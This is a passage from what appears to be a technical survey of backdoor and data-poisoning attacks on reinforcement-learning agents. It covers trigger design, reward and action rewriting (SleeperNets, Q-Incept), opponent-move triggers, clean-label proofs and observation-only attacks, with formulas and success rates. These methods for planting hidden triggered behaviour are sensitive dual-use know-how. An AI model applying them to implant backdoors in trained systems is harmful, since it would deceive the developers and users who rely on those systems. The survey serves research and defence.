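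Yang and colleagues' agent walks across a grid with holes and sees only the squares next to it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, but the attacker wants it to go to the top left. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for one time step. The agent then heads for the attacker's corner even though the patch has gone, whereas in the Atari attack the patch has to stay on the screen.

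The agent can do this because its policy is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. During training, the agent alternates between a normal environment and one that shows the trigger at a random moment. After that moment, it earns +1 for reaching the attacker's corner and −1 for ending in the user's corner or a hole. About half of the episodes contain the trigger, though the share depends on how well the agent is doing at each task. This attack therefore uses far more poison than TrojDRL.

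On grids of 17 by 17 squares with 30 holes, the clean and poisoned agents reached the user's corner 94.8 and 93.4 per cent of the time without the trigger. (The sentence that gives these figures attributes both to the poisoned agent, evidently a misprint.) On other grids the backdoor was less reliable:

| Grid | Clean agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger shown |
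|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of 1,000 trials in which the agent reached the intended corner. On the empty grid, the agent went to the attacker's corner without having seen the trigger. All 1,000 trials there are identical, so the 0 per cent reflects the same failure repeated. Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's memory. After the trigger, a few memory cells moved to unusual values and stayed there. Changing some of these cells by hand switched the agent's destination without affecting its ability to avoid holes. On the empty grid, a long run of ordinary observations pushed such cells to the same unusual values. A user who tested the agent on unfamiliar grids might therefore discover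 the backdoor by accident.

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

In both attacks so far, the attacker changes what the agent sees. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls a patch on one observation an instant trigger and distinguishes it from a sequential trigger, which extends over several steps. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used a sequential trigger that needs no access to the agent's observations. The victim's opponent in a two-player game activates the backdoor by making certain moves.

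The attacker is a developer who trains the victim's policy and delivers it to the user. The developer first trains a separate agent to lose. Simply standing still can be a slow way to lose, for example if the agent blocks the opponent's path. Wang and colleagues therefore turned the game's reward $R$ upside down and added a penalty $c$, a negative number, for every step:

$$\max \sum_t \gamma^t\,(c - R_t)$$

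The agent does best under this rule by losing badly and quickly. In the four test games, it lost in 12 to 51 per cent fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Speed matters because the final policy is again an LSTM, which has to retain the trigger in memory until the game is lost but gradually forgets it.

Next, the developer combines the losing agent with a good player in a simple program that plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger, then switches to losing. Delivering this program would reveal the backdoor, so the developer records its games and trains an LSTM to choose the same action as the program in each recorded state. This is *imitation learning*, and the training data has labels again because each recorded action serves as the correct answer for its state. The program receives a signal when the trigger occurs, but the recordings omit that signal, so the LSTM has to recognise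 the trigger from the opponent's movements.

The trigger was a short spell of standing still. Wang and colleagues ran the attack in a physics simulator with four-legged "ants" and two-legged "humans":

| Game | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Victim loses, no trigger | Victim loses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
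| You Shall Not Pass (humans) | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo (humans) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The remaining matches were ties. The trigger lowered the victim's chance of winning in every game, by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also write that it raised the chance of losing by 4 to 33 points, but this isn't true of Run to Goal with humans, where the victim lost less often and 69 per cent of matches were tied. That result would satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the victim winning, but not one who wants to win.

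TrojDRL reports a test of its patch on a normal agent, but Wang and colleagues report no games between a normal agent and an opponent that stands still. An opponent that stands still should usually be easier to beat, so the backdoor probably caused most of the drop in wins. It is harder to say how many of the ties it caused.

Longer triggers worked better. In Run to Goal with ants, the victim won 41 per cent of games after a trigger of 5 steps of standing still and 5 per cent after one of 100 steps. The attack also needed a large share of poisoned training data. In the same game, the victim still won 44 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and 26 per cent at a rate of 40 per cent. The 40 per cent rate is over a thousand times TrojDRL's, but the developer produces all the training data and the user never sees it.

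### Triggers that belong to the environment

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a pattern that the game itself never draws, such as a grey patch in the corner of an Atari screen, a simple trigger. An *in-distribution trigger* is a pattern that the unaltered environment can produce, such as a particular arrangement of objects. An attacker may be able to create one without touching the agent's sensors or software, and it should be harder for anomaly detectors to detect.

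One method trains the backdoor as a second task. The agent trains in several copies of the environment in parallel, and in some of them the trigger appears and a different reward applies. This often worked when 10 to 20 per cent of the data contained the trigger. In the Atari game Boxing, a simple trigger was paired with a reversed reward, so that the agent gained by taking punches. Its average score was 52 without the trigger and −60 or −66 with it, depending on whether the agent saw the screen or the game's memory.

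For the in-distribution version, the agent crosses a small grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a cross or T made of lava squares. When the agent sees the trigger, it earns a reward only for stepping into one of those squares. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 tests without the trigger and walked into the marked lava in 94 of 100 tests with it.

In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) extended this to four environments. In Randomized LavaWorld, ten lava squares are placed at random on the grid, and the trigger is present when five of them form a cross. In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object and pick the matching one at the end of a corridor. The trigger is one of about 10 million possible colour combinations on nine wall squares, and it makes the agent pick the wrong object. In the fourth environment,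 a simulated three-wheeled car steers towards a green circle and away from a red one while blocks move around. If two of the blocks stay in certain positions beside the car, it heads for the red circle.

The best agents looked very convincing. For Colorful Memory, the researchers selected agents that succeeded every time, both with and without the trigger. But they also counted how many of all the trained agents reached a success rate of 95 per cent:

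| Environment | Trigger | Clean agents that learned the task | Poisoned agents that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Every observed value scaled or shifted | 92.2% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Pattern of lava squares | 100% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | Colours of wall squares | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Simulated car | Two blocks beside the car | 100% | 99.6% |

These figures cover 240 to 741 poisoned agents per environment and, unlike TrojDRL's results, show how often an attempt fails. In Randomized LavaWorld, six out of seven attempts fell short of the threshold. The threshold makes the attack look somewhat worse than it is, because even the agents that the researchers selected for this environment responded to the trigger as intended only 93 per cent of the time on average. An attacker who runs the training can also train many agents and deliver the best one, but one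 who only supplies a poisoned environment gets a single attempt per victim.

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can take more effort to plant. The comparison between the two lava grids is consistent with this, although the second task is also harder in other ways. The car's trigger is a counterexample, since it is also in-distribution and nearly every agent learned it. The blocks stay at fixed angles and distances from the car, so they produce nearly constant readings at the same positions in its sensor data, which the network can detect almost as easily as a patch in the corner of a screen. The lava cross can appear anywhere in the agent's view and consists of squares that the agent must otherwise avoid.

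Another problem is that poisoned agents in Colorful Memory often picked the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger. The researchers corrected this by training the agents in additional environments with near-matches, where the ordinary reward applied. An attacker who skips this training risks exposing the backdoor during the user's tests.

### Poisoning only the states that matter

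TrojDRL's attacker stamps the patch at regular intervals, regardless of what is happening in the game. In Breakout, much of this poison has little effect, because the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is travelling away from it. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) places triggers only in states with a high *attack value*, where the target action would do the most damage. An example would be the moment when the ball is about to land on the right and the paddle could still reach it.

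BadRL also fits its trigger to the victim. According to *BLAST* (2025), BadRL tunes its trigger patterns using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A pattern strongly associated with the target action is easier for the policy to learn than an arbitrary grey square.

Cui and colleagues report substantial damage after poisoning 0.003 per cent of training steps, about an eighth of TrojDRL's smallest rate. Over 80 million steps, that would be 2,400 poisoned states instead of 20,000. They also activate the trigger only occasionally at test time, whereas Kiourti and colleagues kept their patch on the screen until the agent failed. Occasional activation makes sense because one wrong move at a critical moment can lose a life.

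The attacker needs estimates of each action's value to rank states by the harm a wrong action would do, while regular stamping requires no knowledge of the game. The most harmful states are also those where the agent loses the most later reward by taking the target action, so a fixed bonus is most likely to be too small there.

### From games to other tasks

Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, so the target action is easy to define and count. A robot's controller usually outputs continuous quantities, such as the force on each joint. Kiourti and colleagues thought their attack would probably extend to such controllers but didn't test it. Other experiments suggest that backdoors don't depend on having only a few discrete actions. The backdoor in the simulated car worked with continuous steering, and *TooBadRL* (2025) reports attack success rates of 97 to 98 per cent on three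 simulated tasks (swinging a pendulum, hopping and walking), with normal performance close to that of clean agents.

The games are less informative about whether an attacker could display the trigger. An Atari emulator draws the patch with the same nine pixels in training and in use, but a camera would record it at a different size, angle and brightness each time. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also points out that an attacker can often influence only some of a robot's sensors. Triggers made from the behaviour of other agents partly avoid these difficulties. In an attack on simulated traffic control that *BLAST* summarises, the trigger is a combination of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the poisoned controller responds by braking to cause a crash or a traffic jam. In principle, another driver could create such a combination on a real road.

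Games also make rewards easy to corrupt. The attacker knows that no reward exceeds 1, so a single false point equals the most the agent can earn in one step. A company training a warehouse robot would probably compute the rewards itself, and an outsider would need access to that computation. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues criticise existing research on policy backdoors for assuming full access to training. BACKDOORL's attacker and TrojDRL's strong attacker do have full access. TrojDRL's weak attacker has less, but still sets the agent's rewards. *BAFFLE* (2022) makes a similar objection to attacks on online training, and poisons recorded data instead.

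## Proofs about what poisoning can guarantee

Researchers have proved how often an attacker can force a classifier to make a mistake using only correctly labelled examples, and which behaviours an attacker can make optimal in reinforcement learning. The strongest of these results, from SleeperNets, guarantees a backdoor in any task if the attacker can set rewards freely and the victim learns perfectly.

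### Correctly labelled poisons against any learner

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an attacker who may add any number of training examples as long as every label is correct. The attacker knows the training set, the true labelling rule and the target, but can't change or remove existing examples. The learner picks a rule from a fixed family that includes the true rule, for example the family of all flat boundaries. Clean training examples and test instances come from the same distribution. A test instance is *attackable* if some set of correctly labelled poisons makes the learner misclassify it, and the *attackable rate* is the probability that a random test instance is attackable.

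Correct labels limit the overall damage a poisoning attacker can do. A learner that fits all its training data also fits the clean examples, so its error stays low however many correctly labeled examples the attacker adds. But the attacker may be able to choose where the remaining errors fall.

Suppose each rule labels one interval between 0 and 1 as positive and the rest as negative, and every true label is negative. One learner always picks the longest open interval that contains no negative example. With training points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it picks the gap from 0.6 to 1. An attacker who wants 0.55 misclassified adds negative points to the other gaps until every piece is shorter than 0.1. The gap from 0.5 to 0.6 is then the longest, so the learner labels 0.55 as positive. The same attack works on any new instance, so the attackable rate is 100 per cent, even with enough training points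 to make the longest gap, and hence the error, tiny. Another learner picks the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. Adding correctly labelled examples can only fix its mistakes, so its attackable rate equals its ordinary error.

Blum and colleagues found similarly safe learners for several other families, including unions of a limited number of intervals. They also proved that no safe learner exists for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. In the three-dimensional proof, the data lie on a sphere, and the true boundary cuts the sphere in a circle. The clean training examples all lie on this circle and are positive. To attack a new instance on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that instance, and adds negative examples from it. These labels are correct because the rest of the second circle is on the negative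 side of the boundary. The learner sees a positive circle and a negative circle that touch at the target. The data would look the same if the negative circle were genuine and the positive one poison, in which case the target would be negative. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, so every algorithm gets the target wrong half the time.

This proof needs data that lie on the boundary itself. If all genuine data keep a minimum distance from it, a safe learner exists, but it may need a huge number of clean examples. For data roughly within a unit ball, a margin of 1/8 and more than 256 dimensions $n$, Blum and colleagues proved that in the worst case an attackable rate of $\varepsilon$ takes more than

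$$\frac{e^{(n-1)/128}}{192\,\varepsilon}$$

clean examples. With the 2,048 features of InceptionV3 and a rate of 1 per cent, that is about 4.6 million. The victim in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment had 1,800.

For support vector machines, a similar bound holds even if the attacker adds only one poison, a correctly labelled negative example closer to the target than any positive training example. This is much like a poison frog against frozen features. With 2,048 features, the bound for a rate of 1 per cent is about 1.2 million clean examples. Both bounds describe the worst possible distribution. The proofs also let the attacker place a poison anywhere in the space, whereas a real attacker needs a picture whose features fall at the right point.

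A cap on the number of poisons helps the learner much more. If the attacker can add at most $t$ poisons, the number of clean examples needed grows only a little faster than $t$. The learner splits its data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The poisons can reach at most $t$ blocks, so the vote misclassifies a target only if at least $4t+1$ classifiers trained on clean blocks get it wrong. Some certified defences use the same kind of vote. But each classifier is trained on little data. Protecting CIFAR-10 against 50 poisons this way would take 501 classifiers, each trained on about 100 images.

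### Steering a whole policy

The first proofs for reinforcement learning concern attackers who want an agent to follow a chosen policy everywhere, with no trigger. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) considers a victim who learns from a fixed log that contains every action in every state at least once. The victim uses the log to estimate the transition probabilities and average rewards, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment.

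Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can teach this victim any policy by changing only the rewards in the log. The attacker can choose the action values first and then work out which rewards produce them. Suppose the target action should be worth 1 in every state and every other action 0. The agent will take the target action at the next step too, so the next state is always worth 1, and the required average rewards are

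$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma & \text{for the target action} \\ -\gamma & \text{for any other action} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can usually succeed with smaller changes. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The smallest change that makes moving better by a margin of 1 in both states is to swap the two rewards.

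This freedom depends on a learner that can represent any policy. Ma and colleagues also attacked a standard controller for linear systems, which computes its action as a linear function of the state. Against this controller, the attacker can teach only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to online training, where an attacker alters either rewards or transitions. The attacker knows the environment and interferes only when the agent departs from the target policy. An efficient learner soon follows that policy most of the time, so the attacker interferes less and less often. The total change to the rewards grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of training. Over a million steps, that is on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

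These results allow rewards of any size. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the picture changes if altered rewards have to stay between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
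| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to always stay. An agent that starts in A and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can reduce the reward for moving to B to 0 but no lower, and an agent that makes this move and then stays in B still earns 0.6.

An attacker who can only replace actions does slightly better. If the attacker turns every move into a stay, "moving" from A also earns 0.5, which only ties with the target policy. An attacker who combines the two methods can replace the move with a stay and also report a reward of 0. Moving then appears to earn 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target policy. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination works against any efficient learner as long as the target actions have a positive average reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, and the amount of manipulation again grows roughly with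 $\sqrt{T}$.

Their negative result for rewards assumes that the attacker may not change the reward for the target action. Without this rule, the attacker could succeed by raising the reward for staying in A to 1. The rule limits the total change to rewards, since the agent would otherwise collect the extra reward at almost every step for the rest of training. The negative result for actions does not rule out all such attacks. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives guarantees for attackers who change only actions, under an assumption that restricts the choice of target policy.

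### Two problems with fixed rewards

A backdoor attacker has to change the policy where the trigger appears and leave it unchanged everywhere else. TrojDRL and most later attacks give the agent a fixed reward of $+c$ for taking the target action when the trigger is present and $-c$ for any other action. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that no choice of $c$ works in every task.

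In their first counterexample, the target action ends the episode, and another action leads to a state called Survive, where the agent earns $c$ at every step from then on. Take $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Survive is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At the trigger, the target action pays +1 and nothing follows. The other action pays −1 but leads to Survive, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An agent that learns well will ignore the trigger. With this discounting the attack fails whenever $\gamma$ is above two thirds. (The published proof puts the threshold at one half, because it counts the first payment in Survive at full value.)

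The second counterexample is a task where the attack succeeds at the trigger but spoils the agent's normal behaviour. The agent can reach a finish worth 1 by a fast route with one stop or a slow route with two. At each stop the trigger appears with probability $\beta$, and the poisoned agent takes the target action and earns $c$. The extra stop on the slow route is worth $\gamma^2\beta c$, while the later finish costs $\gamma^2(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore prefers the slow route, even when it sees no trigger, if

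$$\beta c > 1 - \gamma$$

With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a trigger at one stop in ten, the slow route is worth 1.04 and the fast one 1.00. (In the paper the finish also pays $c$, which simplifies the condition to $\beta > 1-\gamma$.)

An attacker can overcome the first problem in a particular task by raising $c$. In the example, a bonus and penalty of 5 would be enough if Survive still gave a reward of 1 per step. But a larger $c$ makes the second problem worse. With $c = 40$ and a poisoning rate of only 0.5 per cent, the agent would take the slow route for any $\gamma$ above 0.8.

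### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets instead uses a dynamic reward. When the trigger is present, the agent's reward is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the next state. In the first counterexample, the target action leads to no further reward, so its reward and total value are both 1. The other action leads to Survive, which is worth 10, so its reward is 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. The discounted future reward of 9 from Survive brings its total value to 0. The target action's total value is always higher by 1, whatever the next state is worth.

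This handles the trigger, but earlier steps need a correction too. Suppose moving to Survive normally gives a reward of 0, so the starting state is worth 9 without the trigger. With the trigger, it is worth only 1. An agent that sometimes found the trigger there would learn to avoid that state. Whenever the trigger appears, the attacker therefore adds the lost 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to the reward for the previous step.

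The proof describes all this as an altered decision process. Let $\delta(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added. The altered process contains every original state and a triggered copy of each. The environment responds to actions exactly as before, but each time it produces a new state $s'$, the agent sees $\delta(s')$ with probability $\beta$ and $s'$ otherwise. Let $a^+$ be the target action, $V'$ the value of the current policy in the altered process, and $\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]$ a number that is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The rewards are:

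| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| From a clean state to a clean state $s'$ | $R(s,a,s')$ |
| From a clean state to a triggered state $\delta(s')$ | $R(s,a,s') - \gamma V'(\delta(s')) + \gamma V'(s')$ |
| From a triggered state to any state $x$ | $\mathbb{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V'(x)$ |

The first lemma is that the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. The value is an average over actions and next states of the reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

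$$V'(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s)) \sum_x T'(x \mid \delta(s),a)\,\big[\mathbb{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V'(x) + \gamma V'(x)\big]$$

Here $T'$ gives the transition probabilities of the altered process. The two terms in $V'(x)$ cancel. The transition probabilities add up to 1, and the only action left in the sum is the target action, so

$$V'(\delta(s)) = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

The second lemma is that every policy has the same value in each clean state as in the original task. The correction in the table's second row replaces the value of the triggered copy with that of the clean state. This leaves the original task's equation for the value of a policy, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1.

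The two theorems follow from these lemmas. By the first lemma, a triggered state can't be worth more than 1, and it reaches 1 only if the policy always takes the target action, so a policy is optimal in the triggered states exactly when it always takes that action. By the second lemma, a policy is optimal in the clean states of the altered process exactly when it is optimal in the original task. Neither theorem depends on the task or on how rarely the trigger appears.

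### What the proof assumes

Triggered states must never occur in the original task, because otherwise the same state would need two different rewards. Ashcraft and Karra's lava crosses, which the unaltered game can produce, break this assumption. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea say that attacks can still succeed if such states are rare enough during training. The trigger must also not make two different states look the same, as a patch might if it covered the only object that distinguished them.

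The attacker must also know the value of every state under the current policy. Nobody knows these values in a large task, so SleeperNets estimates them from finished episodes. TrojDRL's attacker has to set each reward as the step happens, without knowing what comes next. The SleeperNets attacker waits until the episode is over, then edits the record before the training algorithm uses it. The record by then includes all the later rewards, so the attacker can use the return from a step as an estimate of that state's value. If the next three rewards were 0, 0 and 1 and the episode then ended, the estimate at $\gamma = 0.9$ would be 0.81. An estimate from one episode can be too high or too low, but the estimates are right on average. The attacker picks steps at random, adds the trigger to their recorded states, and changes the reward at each chosen step and the one before it. This requires no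 more access than TrojDRL's attacker has, but both attackers have broken into the machine that trains the agent.

The practical attack has two settings that aren't in the proof. One is a constant $c$ that scales the bonus and penalty, as in earlier attacks. The other, $\alpha$, controls how much of the next state's value the attacker subtracts. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker subtracts all of it, and at $\alpha = 0$ the reward at the trigger is fixed again.

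Finally, the victim's algorithm has to find an optimal policy. The rewards in the altered process change whenever the policy changes, so standard proofs that a learner converges in a fixed environment don't apply directly. This may matter less than it seems, because at every stage of training the target action is worth 1 at the trigger and every other action is worth 0. But even in an ordinary task, a neural network can stop improving before it reaches the optimum.

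### Results in six environments

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea tested the attack on two Atari games, a racing game, a simulated motorway, a robot car and a Bitcoin trading task. The victims learned with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. To measure success, the researchers recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation, and calculated how likely the agent was to choose the target action. The figures therefore cover states that the agent reaches when it behaves normally, which may differ from those it would reach after obeying the trigger for a while. They are averages over three trainings:

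| Environment | Limit on poisoned steps | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

Without the trigger, SleeperNets agents earned at least 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's return in every environment. TrojDRL-W cut the return in Car Racing to 26.6 per cent.

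The table compares SleeperNets with restricted versions of two published attacks. TrojDRL-W, the weak version of TrojDRL, can't change the agent's actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger instead of one fitted to the victim's network. These restrictions make it easier to compare the ways of setting rewards, but the table doesn't show how SleeperNets would compare with the full attacks. Highway Merge has few of the high-damage states that BadRL targets, so BadRL-M used much less of its poisoning budget there than the other attacks.

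Dynamic rewards don't explain most of SleeperNets' lead. Without them ($\alpha = 0$), it still reached 100 per cent success in five of the six environments, given a large enough constant $c$. On Highway Merge it did so with $c = 40$, the same value with which TrojDRL-W reached 57.2 per cent, so its advantage there probably comes from editing finished episodes and correcting the previous reward. Dynamic rewards clearly helped on Car Racing, where SleeperNets succeeded 22 to 23 per cent of the time with $\alpha = 0$ and 97 to 100 per cent with $\alpha = 1$.

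The perfect scores are also the best results from several settings. In the trading task, one combination of $\alpha$ and $c$ averaged 66.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which means two training runs succeeded and the third failed completely.

### When rewards have limits

The dynamic reward has to cancel the value of future rewards, so it can become arbitrarily large in magnitude. In the example it was −9, although no ordinary reward was above 1. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea call this the main limitation of SleeperNets, since a victim could look for outliers among the rewards.

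In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) measured poisoned rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple check for values outside the ordinary range would catch these with no false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would defeat the attack even if nobody checked for it.

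Clipping rewards brings back the original problem. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the other action is worth 9. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can give the target action a reward of at most 1, so no reward-setting rule can make it as valuable as the other action. TrojDRL's strong attacker could force the agent to take the target action more often, but this wouldn't increase the action's value.

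The new attack, Q-Incept, rewrites the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent made a good choice, adds the trigger to the recorded state, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the example, the record now shows that the target action led to the state that pays 1 at every step:

| Attack, with rewards between 0 and 1 | Value of target action | Value of other action |
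|---|---|---|
| Fixed or dynamic rewards | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with forced actions | 1 | 9 |
| Rewritten actions | 10 | 9 |

The attacker also picks steps where the agent made a bad choice and leaves the recorded action unchanged, so the agent learns that disobeying the trigger leads to bad outcomes. To find both kinds of step, the attacker trains a separate network on the victim's data to estimate action values.

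This fits what Rangi and colleagues had proved about policies without triggers, where bounded rewards also forced the attacker to tamper with actions. But it is a change of position for Rathbun and colleagues, who in *SleeperNets* had called changes to actions unnecessary and easier to detect. Q-Incept falsifies the action only in the stored data, so a victim who kept a separate log of the actions sent to the environment could discover the difference.

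Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems like those for SleeperNets, but with rewards inside the ordinary range. The first is slightly weaker than they state, because their proof leaves out the clipping. With clipping, it only follows that no action is better than the target action. The normally best action can tie with the target action if the previous and current rewards are both at the bottom of the range, as they often are in games where most steps give no reward. The practical attack avoids the tie because it always gives the maximum reward for the target action and the minimum for any other.

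In their experiments, all the attacks had to keep rewards within the range already seen in training. The figures are averages over five trainings:

| Environment | Poisoned steps | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
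| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to poison because the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. A wrong move in Frogger can end the game at once, so the target action has to make up for more lost future reward. To test whether Q-Incept succeeds because it rewrites actions, they removed only that step in the network-defence task, and the success rate fell below 5 per cent.

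### Optimal policies and trained networks

Q-Incept's theorems guarantee that the target action is at least as good as any other in every triggered state of every task. Yet on Highway Merge, with one training step in ten poisoned, the agents took that action only 61.6 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. Rathbun and colleagues offer three likely reasons: all rewards in this task are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for choosing other actions; agents finish learning very quickly; and a crash ends the episode at once. The speed of learning is not part of the decision process. The positive rewards and the crashes are, but they make the backdoor harder to learn without changing which policy is optimal.

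The theorems also hold at any poisoning rate above zero, because they concern what is best in a triggered state, not how often the agent meets one. But a network needs enough poisoned examples to learn from. When Rathbun, Amato and Oprea varied the rate on Highway Merge, using the version of SleeperNets with $\alpha = 0$, the attack succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time with 0.1 per cent of steps poisoned and 95.1 per cent of the time with 0.25 per cent. The proofs do not predict the poisoning rate at which such a jump will occur.

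Another gap is that the proofs treat each state separately, so a policy can change its action in a triggered state without changing anything else. The victims in Ma and colleagues' main result and in Rangi and colleagues' proofs face a finite list of states and can store a separate action for each. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, which can help or hurt an attacker. A network trained on the trigger in a few thousand states may respond to it in millions of others, but this training may also disturb the agent's behaviour in clean states. In the same Highway Merge test, poisoning 5 per cent of steps reduced the agents' ordinary return to an average of 77 per cent of a clean agent's, with wide variation between training runs.

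A counterexample proves that poisoning with fixed rewards fails in at least one task, but TrojDRL-W, which uses fixed rewards, still succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time in Breakout. A developer can't rely on the theorem for protection unless the task resembles the counterexample, where the target action loses the agent far more future reward than the attacker can add.

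## Experiments with weaker attackers, including trials on robots

The attackers in SleeperNets and Q-Incept edit rewards or actions on the machine that trains the agent. Other researchers have tried attacks that change only the observations, only a published dataset, or only the simulator. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to a clean-label image is a training record in which the agent took the recorded action, the environment gave the recorded reward, and the observation looks normal to anyone who checks it.

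### Changing only what the agent sees

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, applied gradient matching to agents that play Atari games. (Three of the four had also worked on Witches' Brew.) Their attacker chooses a target state $s^*$, such as one particular screen, and a target action $a^+$. The attacker can't touch the agent's actions or rewards, and may change each colour value in an observation by at most $\varepsilon$ levels out of 255. The attacker's loss is low when the agent is likely to take the target action in the target state:

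$$L_{adv}(\theta) = -\ln \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s^*)$$

The attacker then looks for changes $\Delta$ to a batch of experience $D$ that turn the training gradient towards the gradient of this loss:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{train}(D+\Delta;\theta),\; \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta)\big)$$

An agent can learn something false even when its actions and rewards are true. Suppose an agent with a very simple policy can move left or right, and its score for "left" is a weighted sum of the pixels. Training raises the weights of the pixels that were bright at the time when moving left turns out better than expected, and lowers them when moving right does. An attacker who wants "left" in the target state finds the pixels that are bright there, then brightens them slightly in steps where "left" did well and darkens them slightly where "right" did well.

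In Breakout, changes of a single level were enough to make agents take any of the game's four actions in the target state, without reducing their overall performance. But this was an easy test, because unpoisoned agents chose all four actions about equally often in that state, so the choice probably mattered little.

Seaquest has 18 actions. In the target state, unpoisoned agents moved up and right while firing 72 per cent of the time, and moved left 0.1 per cent of the time. Foley and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training data and averaged over ten agents for each target action:

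| Target action | Probability, changes up to 1 level | Probability, changes up to 8 levels | Benign return, changes up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 65.6% | 858 |
| Down and left | 78.6% | 85.3% | 842 |
| Up and right | 76.3% | 88.0% | 2,139 |

Unpoisoned agents earned 1,696, so three of the four backdoors cut the agent's return by nearly half. A developer who had also trained a clean agent would notice the drop. The backdoor for moving up and right may have done no harm because the agents already moved in nearly that way. The poisoned share of the data, 25 per cent, is far more than the 1 per cent or less typical of attacks on image classifiers, though Foley and colleagues describe it as very small.

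Another experiment used a trigger, a pattern of vertical lines covering a quarter of the screen. With 5 per cent of the observations poisoned, Breakout agents took the target action with an average probability of 97 to 99.5 per cent across 1,024 different screens with the pattern.

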